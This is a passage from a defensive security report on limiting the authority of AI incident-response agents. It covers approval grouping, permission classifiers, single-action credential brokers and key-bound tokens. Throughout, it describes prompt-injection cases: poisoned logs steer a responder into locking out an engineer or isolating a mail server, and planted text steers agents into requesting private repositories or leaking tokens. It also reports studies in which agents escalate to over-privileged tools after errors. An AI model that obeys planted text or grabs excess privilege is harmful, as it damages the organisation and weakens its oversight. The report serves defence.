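Showing an approver related requests together can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. In a simulated example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding agent is asked to summarise public bug reports, but a planted instruction makes it request access to one private code repository after another. The broker combines 22 of these requests into a single decision for the owner, who can see that summarising public reports doesn't require access to 22 private repositories. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it with real approvers. The agent also gained access to eight repositories before the owner saw any requests, because the proposed system grants requests automatically until they use up a budget.

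Grouping also makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by asking repeatedly. If an approver accepts each harmful request with a probability of 24%, and the decisions are independent, five attempts give the attacker a 75% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.76⁵). If the broker blocks further requests after the first refusal, the chance stays at 24%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a suspicious approver will probably stay suspicious, but analysts on different shifts may not know about each other's refusals.

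A refusal should also cover other ways of achieving the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another route. A responder that can't disable the engineer's account might isolate the engineer's laptop instead, which could keep the engineer out for just as long. If the broker treats this as a new request about a different product, the next approver may never learn of the refusal.

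### Settings that weaken approval

Some organisations never require human approval. Compass Security describes weaknesses it often finds when assessing customers' Entra directories, although it gives no counts. Some customers have paid for licences that include PIM but don't use it. Others use it for Global Administrator but leave other, similarly powerful roles permanently active. In many directories, activating even the most powerful roles requires only multifactor authentication. Maximum activation periods longer than four hours are also common.

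In a demonstration, Compass Security acted as an attacker with tokens stolen from an administrator who had already completed multifactor authentication. It found that the administrator was eligible for Conditional Access Administrator, a role that controls the organisation's login rules. The role didn't require approval, so Compass Security activated it for five hours through Microsoft Graph, giving the justification "CAP Change". PIM accepted the activation immediately because the tokens already recorded a completed second factor. Compass Security then switched off a policy named for enforcing multifactor authentication on all users. If approval had been mandatory, someone else would have had to agree to the activation.

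Without an approval requirement, a requester in effect approves their own request. With agents, this can also happen when approval is required. An agent's sponsor might submit a request on its behalf and also be the approver for the access package. Or an agent might persuade the analyst it works for that it needs more access, then send the approval request to that analyst. In both cases the log would show an approval, but nobody independent would have reviewed the request.

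Attackers can also target the approver's account. SpecterOps, a security company whose BloodHound software maps attack routes through an organisation's accounts, lists control of an approver as one such route. An attacker who takes over that account can approve a role's activation and so escalate privileges. The approver need not hold any powerful role, so the organisation may protect the account less carefully than an administrator's. The account should be protected at least as well as the role it can unlock.

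Even a well-protected approver reviews a request only when the role is activated. In a second demonstration by Compass Security, the attacker holds a stolen token that can't activate a role, so he waits until the token's owner activates one, then uses the token to obtain the new privileges. An approver would have seen nothing wrong, because the owner's request was genuine. A manipulated agent creates the same problem without theft if it reads the poisoned log after the analyst has approved a justified elevation.

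### Which requests need an approver

Compass Security recommends requiring approval for the most powerful roles, which administrators need only for occasional short tasks. It advises against requiring approval for lower-level roles that staff use every day, because approval adds little there and causes fatigue. It allows for stricter settings if a lower-level role is rarely used or permits sensitive changes.

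The same division makes sense for automated responders. Approval is most useful before the agent disables an administrator's account, isolates a server that thousands of people depend on, or obtains a role it has never used. These actions can do serious damage, and they should be rare enough that the approver can phone the account's owner or ask a colleague. Approval is least useful for a steady stream of similar requests, such as isolating one employee laptop after another, because the approver has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

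In Canale's simulation, a policy of having a human review every alert required 76 reviews a day and slowed containment. Letting the model automatically contain high-confidence cases reduced this to 6. After 50 prompts, the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one dangerous command in 20. They were doing a different job, but the comparison suggests that an analyst with 76 reviews a day might easily miss the one request to disable an administrator. Sending the rare, severe requests to a separate queue would make them much easier to notice.

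## Can software grant only the authority that one task needs?

Software can limit a credential to one action on one resource, but it is much less reliable at working out which permissions a task needs. In one 2026 test, a small classifier removed most of an agent's unnecessary permissions but also left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed. Neither technique detects when an attacker has misled a responder into picking the wrong account.

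An organisation can try to predict which permissions a task will need before the agent starts, or it can wait until the agent proposes an action and issue a credential for that action alone. Either method could replace the human approver or leave the approver with less to judge. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate from whether the software follows it. Predicting permissions is an attempt to get the policy right, while issuing single-action credentials makes the software follow it.

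### Predicting permissions from a task description

Organisations give people permissions by role because nobody has time to reassign them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could read it and choose the permissions in well under a second. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this idea on 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. An independent expert agreed with almost all of the labels.

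The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A role limit lists everything the department may ever use, a classifier reads the task description and predicts what the task needs, and fixed rules forbid certain dangerous combinations.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters (tiny by current standards), on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the system requires a higher score for riskier permissions. At the standard setting, the thresholds are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, from the highest risk level to the lowest. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which had six worked examples in its instructions.

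| At the standard setting | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lacked a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks that received a permission they did not need | 23% | 42% |
| Precision (share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over permission types) | 0.897 | 0.842 |

The smaller model, RoBERTa-large, granted fewer permissions than Haiku, but their overall accuracy was almost the same. The test had only 100 tasks, so the measured rates are rough. The true share of tasks left without a permission they needed could be anywhere from about 14% to 30% for RoBERTa-large and from 6% to 19% for Haiku.

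Noyan also measured how much exposure the system removes. Each of the 15 permissions has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31 points. The exposure removed is the combined weight of the permissions the system takes away from an agent that starts with all 15. The role limit alone removed an average of 8.65 points per task, or 27.9%. Adding the classifier, at a slightly stricter setting, raised this to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

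The 84.4% figure overstates the system's performance, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier without the role limit scored 84.2%, and the extra 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the role limit removed a required permission. With both layers active, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The baseline also inflates the figure, since few organisations would give an agent every permission on the list. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure left by the role limit alone, which is a fairer measure of what it adds.

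The remaining authority matters more for a manipulated agent, because an attacker can misuse even the authority that the task needs. The classifier on its own left 4.89 points per task, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary. A responder whose task is to contain an intrusion may need to disable accounts, and even a perfect classifier would grant that authority.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deployment that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision to be at least 0.90. Neither RoBERTa-large nor Haiku met both conditions at any of six settings. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission. At its loosest, Haiku reduced that share to 10%, just short of the target, but its precision fell to 0.697. The closest Noyan came to a solution was using a fixed list of allowed cases,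 instead of RoBERTa-large, to decide one troublesome permission, sending email outside the company. This brought precision to 0.940 and the share of tasks lacking a permission down to 18%.

Noyan doubts that a better classifier would help much, because some of the permissions are too coarse. The "read a database" permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, and it accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess. A responder's "disable a user" permission would also be too coarse, since it would cover both a summer intern and the engineer who runs the backups.

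Larger models make both kinds of error too. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that they didn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a result of this kind as evidence that making a model stricter or more lenient won't fix the problem. A stricter setting would reduce unnecessary grants but withhold more of the access that tasks need.

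### When the attacker helps to write the task

Noyan tested the classifier only on legitimate tasks, so the results don't measure how it handles an attack. Noyan warns that an attacker can influence the task description and that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description".

For many agents this risk is manageable, because a trusted person writes the task before the agent reads anything hostile. One design compared in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a study of coding agents, relies on that order. Software writes a policy from the trusted task description before any planted text arrives, and the policy applies to the whole job.

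A responder often has no such moment, because its task starts with an alert that the attacker may have caused and partly worded. Suppose an attacker names a malicious program "domain-admin-credential-dump". If the system copies that name into the task description, the classifier may well conclude, from a correct reading of the description, that the task requires permission to disable administrators.

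The attacker can also do something, without planting any text, that looks like a more serious incident than the one he cares about, so that an accurate alert calls for wider permissions. A filter for hidden instructions wouldn't catch this, because there are none.

As with approval requests, it is safer to build the task description from facts that an outsider can't write, such as the identifier of the detection rule. The organisation could then decide in advance which permissions each kind of alert unlocks. A malware alert on an employee's laptop might let the responder isolate that laptop and revoke its owner's sessions, but do nothing else. An attacker could still choose which alert to set off, but he would get a set of permissions that somebody had already considered. A lookup table would then determine most permissions, and the classifier would be useful mainly for suggesting what the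 table should contain. Incidents that don't fit the table would go to a person.

The task also has to be specific. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests a design that authorises only the operations a user's task implies. Some of its 100 tasks are deliberately vague, and the design is supposed to block the calls an agent makes for those. "Investigate and contain this incident" is also a very vague task.

### Limits that ignore the description

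Noyan's third layer has three rules that don't use the task description as input, so an attacker can't get past them by changing its wording. One rule stops an agent that can read a database from also sending web requests, because with both abilities it could send the data out of the company. The rule exempts the department whose normal work requires both.

While the classifier was working, these rules removed nothing. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it. In that test, the rules reduced the weighted exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and not at all in the other three. They also blocked 20 of the security department's 90 legitimate tasks. Nineteen of the blocked tasks needed web requests but not the database. The role limit included both permissions, so the rule removed one. Checking the combination when the agent tries to use the second permission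 should avoid nearly all of these mistakes, though Noyan has not tested that version.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a credential broker with a stricter ban. An agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or communicate externally within one session. The ban still applies after the agent gives up a permission, because whatever it has read remains in the model's context.

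Applied literally, this would rule out the usual design of an automated responder, in which one agent reads logs that attackers write to, looks up staff records, and then disables an account. To comply, an organisation would have to split the job between an agent that investigates and a separate session that acts. The second session would never see the raw logs. It would receive a short structured request, such as "isolate laptop 4471", and carry it out. A manipulated investigator could still name the wrong laptop, but it couldn't pass on a paragraph of the attacker's text if the request format has no room for one.

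### A credential for one action

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether to authorise each tool call an agent makes, instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, June 2026) describes a working prototype of this kind, a credential broker for changes to cloud infrastructure. The agent never holds a credential that can make such a change.

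Their example is an agent that wants to open port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic, to a range of internal addresses.

1. The agent writes an action contract. This names the operation, the target, the exact parameters, any further constraints and a risk level. Here it names one firewall group, port 443 and the address range.
2. A separate admission service checks the contract against the company's firewall policy. If the contract passes, the service signs a certificate containing the contract, the state of the target at that moment, a validity period and a number that works only once. He and Yu describe this service in a companion paper, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026).
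3. The agent sends the certificate to the broker with its request, and the broker makes eight checks. The signature must be genuine, the request must match the contract, and the certificate must be in date. The security policy must be the same version as before, and nobody may have revoked the certificate. The target must not have changed too much since admission, and the number must be unused. Finally, the cloud platform or the broker must be able to enforce every limit in the contract.
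4. The broker records the number as used. A second request with the same certificate will fail, even if the first never finished.
5. The broker obtains a temporary cloud credential for that operation on that target.
6. The broker makes the change and signs a record of the outcome.

The broker refuses if the agent obtains a certificate for port 443 and then asks for port 22, because the request doesn't match the contract. It also refuses if somebody removes that part of the network in the meantime, because the target has changed.

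Only the certificate is single-use. The cloud credential in step 5 lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, and 15 minutes on AWS, the minimum AWS allows. Someone who stole it from the broker might be able to repeat the operation before it expires, although other checks limit what the credential can do.

The arrangement also depends on the cloud platform rejecting changes from anything on the agent's side except the broker. An agent with a forgotten administrator key could bypass the broker. The broker is also an attractive target for attackers.

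### What the broker's tests cover

He and Yu ran 5,000 trials of each configuration on live cloud services. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change, which takes 12.5 milliseconds without it. It added 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, which usually takes 85, according to the detailed measurements, although the paper's conclusion gives the added time as about 195. Most of the extra time went on looking up the target's current state and obtaining the credential. Either delay is trivial for a responder, since the model in Canale's tests took 6.1 seconds to judge an alert.

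He and Yu also sent the broker nine kinds of invalid request or simulated fault, with 1,000 cases of each. These included reused certificates, altered parameters and requests with no valid certificate. The broker blocked all 9,000. This is a good sign, but the designers had built the broker to catch these failures, and repeating each one a thousand times is little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who finds another way in. They also crashed the broker 50 times, half of them during or just after a change, and it made no duplicate changes.

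The check for changes in the target may cause more trouble for a responder than it did in the tests. With zero tolerance for changes, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload because the target had changed in the background, even if only a description or tag was different. During an intrusion, the attacker and several defenders may be changing the same systems at once. An attacker who could edit a server's tags might do so to keep invalidating the certificates for isolating it. The design lets an organisation compare only the facts that matter for the action, and a responder would need that setting.

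The eight checks don't cover whether the action is a good idea. He and Yu say that the broker will execute a harmful contract if the admission service has approved it. In the earlier example, planted log entries make an engineer look like a data thief. The responder proposes to disable the engineer's account. The contract describes the action accurately, the account exists and nothing has changed since admission. If the admission service accepts the evidence, all eight checks pass and the engineer is locked out.

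Single-action credentials limit what else an attacker gets by manipulating a responder. With a two-hour role, the responder could disable every ordinary account in the directory, but with single-action credentials it needs a new certificate for each account. Locking out 50 people then takes 50 requests, which the admission service can refuse from the third onward. A human approver, if the organisation wants one, would also see a specific action instead of a role.

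### Standard building blocks

Three existing mechanisms can enforce part of the restriction, but none of them makes a credential single-use by itself.

| Mechanism | What it can restrict | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS session policy | Operations and resources for one temporary credential | In regular use |
| OAuth rich authorization request | Whatever details the receiving product defines, such as an action and an account | Published standard since May 2023 |
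| Transaction token | The purpose and selected parameters of one request as it passes between services | Draft, close to submission for approval |

A program that assumes an AWS role can attach a session policy, an extra set of restrictions for that one session. The resulting credential allows only what both the role and the session policy allow. A broker could therefore hold a role that covers a thousand servers and issue a credential for one of them. The He and Yu prototype uses session policies this way, but AWS can't always express finer details such as the port number. When it can't, the broker checks the content of each request before forwarding it.

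Programs commonly obtain access tokens through the OAuth standard. An ordinary OAuth request lists "scopes", which are short labels such as "manage users". RFC 9396, an extension published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a request include a structured description of the access needed, such as permission to disable one particular account. This is called a rich authorization request. The RFC defines how to send the description but leaves most of its content to each product. If an EDR product supports only "manage devices", naming one laptop in the request does not narrow the access.

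Transaction tokens address a later stage, when one request passes through several internal services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token service that exchanges the caller's access token for a signed record of who started the request, its purpose and selected parameters. Each service passes the record on and can check that nobody has altered it. The record lasts minutes at most. Software can also start a transaction itself in response to an event, as a responder would after an alert.

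This would stop a compromised service in the middle from changing "isolate laptop 4471" to "isolate the mail server". It wouldn't help if the responder had originally asked to isolate the mail server, because the signature shows only that the parameters are unchanged. The tokens are also designed for services under one set of security controls, and a responder typically calls products from several vendors.

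The IETF specification for transaction tokens was still at draft 11 on 23 November 2026. The working group had reached consensus and planned to send the draft to the steering group for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a way to use these tokens for AI agents without a new token type, but it is a single-author draft with an expiry date of 23 November.

### Agents that reach for more than they need

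A single-action credential is only as narrow as the action the agent proposes, and many agents propose broader actions than the task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 language models as agents in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. For instance, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skipped the usual checks.

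Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. A scenario counted if, within five turns, the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest at 2.6%.

The researchers deliberately made the lower-privilege tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Most of the bad choices followed those errors. GPT-5.2 made 53 bad choices. It picked a powerful tool straight away in 5 of them, after one lower-privilege tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

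Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that the original measure also misses some unnecessary escalation. Every lower-privilege tool works on the second attempt, so an agent never needs a powerful one, but the measure doesn't count cases where an agent tries all three lower-privilege tools once and then escalates. In their own runs, Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios and used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.5% and 7.9%.

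Failed calls are common during an intrusion because laptops go offline and defenders overload services with queries. Yang and colleagues found some of the highest rates in their infrastructure category, which includes security operations (46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, for example). An attacker might also cause the failures. If he disconnects an infected laptop whenever the responder tries to isolate it, the responder may disable the owner's account or block a whole network segment. Neither study tested this attack, which would require no planted text.

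Giving up too early is also a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks in the follow-up by Parkinson and colleagues, mostly because it tried each lower-privilege tool once, reported the errors and stopped. That restraint is good in a personnel system, but a responder that stops after a momentary fault leaves the infected laptop on the network.

Labels and instructions help somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege level and instructed the model to prefer the lowest and to retry before escalating. The share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3%.

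General safety training does not reliably stop models from choosing more privilege than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more afterwards, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed at privilege worked better and cut the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%. Tu and Tu trained a model of similar size on 1,500 tasks of their own, and the share of test runs in which it exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They selected the best of three training runs, and they too recommend keeping external controls.

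Newer models have replaced those tested in both tool-choice studies and may do better. However, Tu and Tu report that *FORTIS* (2026), a related benchmark, found substantial over-privilege in a group of ten models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

An organisation can have the admission service compare the alternatives instead of relying on the model to limit its own requests. If a responder requests permission to disable an account when revoking its sessions would be enough, the service can reject the request and offer a certificate for the narrower action. If isolating a laptop fails because of a timeout, the service can issue another certificate for the same laptop without granting broader authority.

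## What do short-lived and key-bound tokens prevent?

Both kinds of token limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy. A short lifetime makes the copy useless within minutes or hours, and a key-bound token fails on any machine that lacks the matching private key. Neither stops a manipulated agent, which has the right token and key. Key binding is also currently hard to get for responders. Microsoft's instructions for isolating a machine and for revoking a user's sessions still require an ordinary bearer token.

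### How a product checks a token

Many access tokens use a format called JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of facts with a digital signature. An example token in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, lists the platform that issued it, the account it represents, a start time, and an expiry time one hour later.

A product that receives such a token can verify the signature and compare the expiry time with its own clock without contacting the identity platform. With other kinds of token, the product has to query the platform to check whether the token is still active.

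None of these checks depends on who sent the token. If a thief copies a bearer token and sends it from another country, its signature and expiry time are still valid because they are part of the token.

The responder also reveals its token to every product it calls. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) warn in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that a malicious or compromised product can try the tokens it receives on other products. Naming the one intended product in each token can prevent this, but they report that many organisations have found it too cumbersome.

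A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment in its lifetime can use it for 30 minutes on average, compared with 2.5 minutes for a five-minute token. But if the responder authenticates with a secret stored beside the token in a file, a thief who copies both can keep requesting new tokens until someone replaces the secret.

### Tokens tied to a certificate

Key binding relies on a key pair. The responder keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can verify the signatures. A certificate is a file that contains the public key and usually names its owner.

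RFC 8705, a standard by Campbell and colleagues, uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too.

1. The responder connects to the identity platform. During the handshake, the exchange that sets up the encrypted connection, it sends its certificate and makes a signature with its private key.
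2. The platform verifies the signature. This proves that the responder has the private key and hasn't just copied somebody's certificate.
3. The platform computes the certificate's fingerprint, a short value that is practically unique to that file. It writes the fingerprint into the token and signs the token.
4. The responder connects to the EDR product with the same certificate, which again requires the private key, and sends the token.
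5. The product computes the fingerprint of the certificate used for the connection and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, the product must refuse the request.

A thief can't replace the fingerprint with his own, because that would invalidate the platform's signature on the token.

The EDR product uses the certificate only to check the key, so it doesn't have to trust the issuer, and the responder can even create the certificate itself. But the product has to ask for the certificate during the handshake, before the token arrives. The vendor therefore has to plan for mutual TLS in advance, and Campbell and colleagues expect some vendors to offer it at a separate address.

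Many online products use a load balancer that ends the encrypted connection and passes requests to the servers behind it. The load balancer must also pass on the certificate, but the standard doesn't specify how. Certificates aren't secret, so an outsider who can forge that internal message can supply the responder's certificate and pass the comparison.

A responder can also get an unbound token by accident. If a program registered for certificate-bound tokens connects to the identity platform without mutual TLS, the standard lets the platform either refuse the request or issue an unbound token. An organisation should check which its platform does.

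### A signature on every request

DPoP (Fett et al., RFC 9449) puts the proof of possession in the request instead of the connection, so it can work where mutual TLS isn't practical.

1. The responder creates a key pair and asks the identity platform for a token. It attaches a proof, which is a small signed message that contains its public key.
2. The platform verifies the proof and ties the token to that public key, usually by writing the key's fingerprint into the token.
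3. For each request to a product, the responder signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the web address it is for, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token.
4. The product verifies the signature, checks that the key matches the one in the token, and checks that the other details match the request.

A DPoP proof covers a request's address but not its body. Microsoft's interface for isolating a machine puts the machine's identifier in the address, so if it supported DPoP, nobody could reuse a proof for one laptop to isolate the mail server. An interface that put the identifier in the body wouldn't have that protection. DPoP relies on TLS to stop anyone from altering the body in transit.

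Someone who captures both a token and a proof could send the same request again. Fett and colleagues therefore require products to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. Products can also remember each proof's unique number and refuse duplicates, but this is difficult when several servers behind one address don't share their records.

An attacker who briefly controls the responder can also make it sign proofs dated for next week, because the responder chooses the time written in each proof, and then take them away with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. A product can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the product supplied. If a product doesn't require this, Fett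 and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens. Each proof contains the fingerprint of one token, so nobody can prepare proofs for a token that doesn't exist yet.

### Getting a certificate without a stored secret

Key binding and short lifetimes both work better if the responder has no long-lived secret to steal. SPIFFE, an open specification for workload identities, can remove the need for such a secret by giving each program a short-lived certificate. The certificate contains the program's identifier, which is made up of the organisation's domain and the program's name.

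SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the specification, issues these certificates. It relies on a helper program on each machine, called an "agent" (not an AI agent). On an AWS server, the process works roughly as follows.

1. An administrator registers the responder with a central SPIRE server and lists properties that identify it, such as the user account it runs under or the location of its program file.
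2. The helper starts and sends the central server an identity document that AWS issued for that machine. The central server asks AWS whether the document is valid.
3. The helper requests certificates for the programs registered to that machine, and the central server signs them.
4. The responder asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't need a password or token to ask.
5. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, looks up its properties and compares them with the registration.
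6. If they match, the responder receives its private key and certificate.

By default, a certificate lasts one hour and the central server's signing key lasts 24 hours, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The helper replaces certificates automatically before they expire.

SPIRE can also issue a JWT in place of a certificate, with a default lifetime of five minutes. SPIFFE recommends certificates whenever possible, because anyone who intercepts a JWT can use it to impersonate the program it was issued to. However, a JWT is sometimes the only option when there is a load balancer between two programs. SPIRE also has an experimental setting for the WIT-SVID, a format that builds on IETF work on tokens tied to a key.

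This method identifies a process, which creates a risk for agents that run commands. SPIFFE assumes that programs are isolated well enough that one can't steal another's credentials. But a shell command generated by the model will often run under the responder's account. If the registration lists only that account, the command can obtain the responder's private key from the helper. An attacker could then use planted text to steal the key itself. The administrator should register more specific properties and run the model's commands under a different account.

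Frequent certificate replacement can also cut access tokens short, because a token tied to a certificate stops working when the responder switches to a new one. If the responder gets a one-hour token when its certificate has 20 minutes left, the token will last at most 20 minutes. Software can handle this by requesting a new token and trying again. DPoP can cause similar interruptions, because a product may require a new value in the proof. Fett and colleagues also warn that clients with frequent network errors may have trouble with strict checks.

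The code around the model should handle temporary credential errors without showing them to the model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, temporary errors often led models to switch to a more powerful tool. If a certificate changes while a responder is trying to isolate a laptop, the responder shouldn't disable an employee's account instead.

### The same token under theft and manipulation

Suppose the responder has a one-hour, certificate-bound token that lets it isolate machines. The token leaks into a log file, and an attacker copies it with forty minutes left but can't use it. If he connects to the EDR product without a certificate, the product has no fingerprint to compare and refuses the request. If he uses his own certificate, its fingerprint doesn't match the one bound to the token, so the product refuses that request too. If he has a copy of the responder's certificate, he still can't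 complete the handshake without the private key.

Another attacker, who never sees the token, plants log entries that make the mail server look like the source of an intrusion, and the responder decides to isolate it. The responder connects with its own certificate, signs with its own private key and sends the token. The token is genuine and unexpired, it allows isolation, and the fingerprints match, so the EDR product cuts off the mail server.

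Key binding worked correctly in both cases. It shows that the request came from the holder of the key, and in the second case it did. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorization decision should consider two separate records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where the text behind the request came from. A key-bound token can help with the first record but contains nothing about where the text came from.

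An attacker who can run code on the responder's machine may be able to copy the private key as well as the token. Keeping the key in hardware that won't export it prevents this, but Fett and colleagues point out that the attacker can still have the hardware sign new proofs for as long as the client is online.

| What the attacker has | With a bearer token | With a key-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | He can use it until it expires | He can't use it |
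| Copies of the token and the private key | He can use the token until it expires | He can use the token until it expires |
| Code running on the responder's machine, with the key in hardware | He can use the token until it expires | He can usually act only while the responder is online |
| Influence over the text the responder reads | The responder can act for him | The responder can act for him |

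An attacker who has the private key can often do more than the table shows. If the responder uses the same key to authenticate to the identity platform, the attacker can request new tokens. Expiry also does little against manipulation of the responder, because the responder gets new tokens as part of its normal work.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

An organisation can prevent the kind of credential leak Tenet demonstrated at DEF CON if it keeps the credentials where neither the model nor its commands can read them.

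*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each agent in a group of containers, which are separate compartments with their own files and processes. One container runs the agent program that drives the model, and others run tool servers, which carry out the agent's requests to particular products. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server, and never to the one running the agent program.

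If a responder worked this way, the model would send the tool server a request to isolate laptop 4471. The tool server would add the token, call the EDR product and return the result. A planted instruction to print the token would fail, because the model would never have received the token. The tool server would still need careful programming, because a detailed error message that included the failed request, for instance, might reveal the token.

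The model can still send the tool server requests that use the token. If planted text leads the model to identify the mail server as the problem, it will send a request for the mail server, and the tool server will add the token just as it did for the laptop.

How much an attacker can do then depends on which requests the tool server accepts. If the server adds the token to every request and forwards it, the agent can do everything the token allows. If the server can only isolate employee laptops, and checks each one against the device inventory, it will refuse to isolate the mail server. The broker by He and Yu also requires a signed approval for each change.

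The tool server itself has to enforce these limits. Agyn's containers share a local network connection, so a command that the model runs in the agent's container might be able to contact the tool server directly and bypass any limits written into the agent program.

Agyn also gives each running agent its own certificate, which platform services use to identify it. By default, the platform stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. The next message starts a new copy with a new identity, but Agyn reattaches the old files and conversation history. Text that an attacker planted can survive in either, so a new certificate does not undo the manipulation.

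Benkovich and Valkov, who work for Agyn's developer, conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services. Their evaluation is a table comparing Agyn's features with those of four other platforms, and they report no attack tests. The design makes it much harder for the model to reveal a secret directly, but the broader claim depends on how well each tool server and access policy works.

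Key binding is a useful addition to this separation, which keeps the model from revealing the token. If the token leaks some other way, such as through the tool server's own log, binding makes it useless to a thief. The private key should also be in the tool server's container, or in hardware that only the tool server can use.

### What responders' products accept

Key binding works only if the product checks the key. An identity platform can write the key's fingerprint into every token, but if the EDR product ignores it, a thief can use the token like any bearer token.

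Microsoft's documentation for two common containment actions gives no sign of key binding. Microsoft requires a program to send a bearer token to isolate a machine through Defender or revoke a user's sessions through Microsoft Graph. A thief who copied a responder's token could probably use either interface from his own machine, unless another control, such as a restriction on network addresses, stopped him.

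Microsoft is developing certificate-bound tokens as an alternative. In November 2025, a draft of Microsoft's *Use mTLS proof-of-possession (mTLS PoP) tokens in MSAL.NET* (2025) described them as an internal Microsoft preview. The draft covered managed identities, which many responders use. By May 2026, the feature had reached a private preview open only to selected clients, according to Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)*. That guide recommends a one-hour token lifetime and a private key stored in hardware.

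The preview supports only tokens that an application obtains for itself, so a responder acting on behalf of a signed-in analyst can't use it. The developer also has to turn the feature on; otherwise, the software uses ordinary bearer tokens.

The guide's sample code for the receiving product has a serious gap. It compares the fingerprints only if the connection includes a certificate and otherwise accepts the token, so a thief could use a stolen token by connecting without a certificate. The server's settings might prevent this by requiring a certificate on every connection. The sample also reads the token without verifying its signature or expiry time, so a developer who copied it would have to add these checks.

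Microsoft has a design similar to DPoP that ties a token to a key and to one type of request at one address. As of July 2025, Microsoft's *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens* described the design as experimental for server applications, the category that includes most responders. Microsoft had software to check these tokens for its own interfaces but offered none to other developers. By default, its sign-in library keeps the private key in memory and replaces it every eight hours.

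Key-bound tokens protect people better than software. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Token Protection Extends to Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK Sessions* (2025) describes a setting that requires an administrator's sign-in to be tied to a registered device. An analyst typing commands on a company laptop can meet this requirement, but a responder that runs on a server under its own identity can't, because the protection starts with a user signing in on the device.

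Organisations that use other vendors' products should check the documentation for each containment action. If the action requires a "Bearer" token and the documentation doesn't mention DPoP or a client certificate, the product probably doesn't check that the caller holds a key. The organisation can still give the token a short lifetime and keep it in a separate tool server.

The IETF has published both binding standards, so the main obstacle is that products haven't adopted them. Even full adoption would leave the harder problems for agents unsolved. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources up to mid-2026 and identified two main gaps: checking each action as the agent attempts it, and limiting the combined effect of actions that are each permitted.

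## How quickly can an agent's access be taken back?

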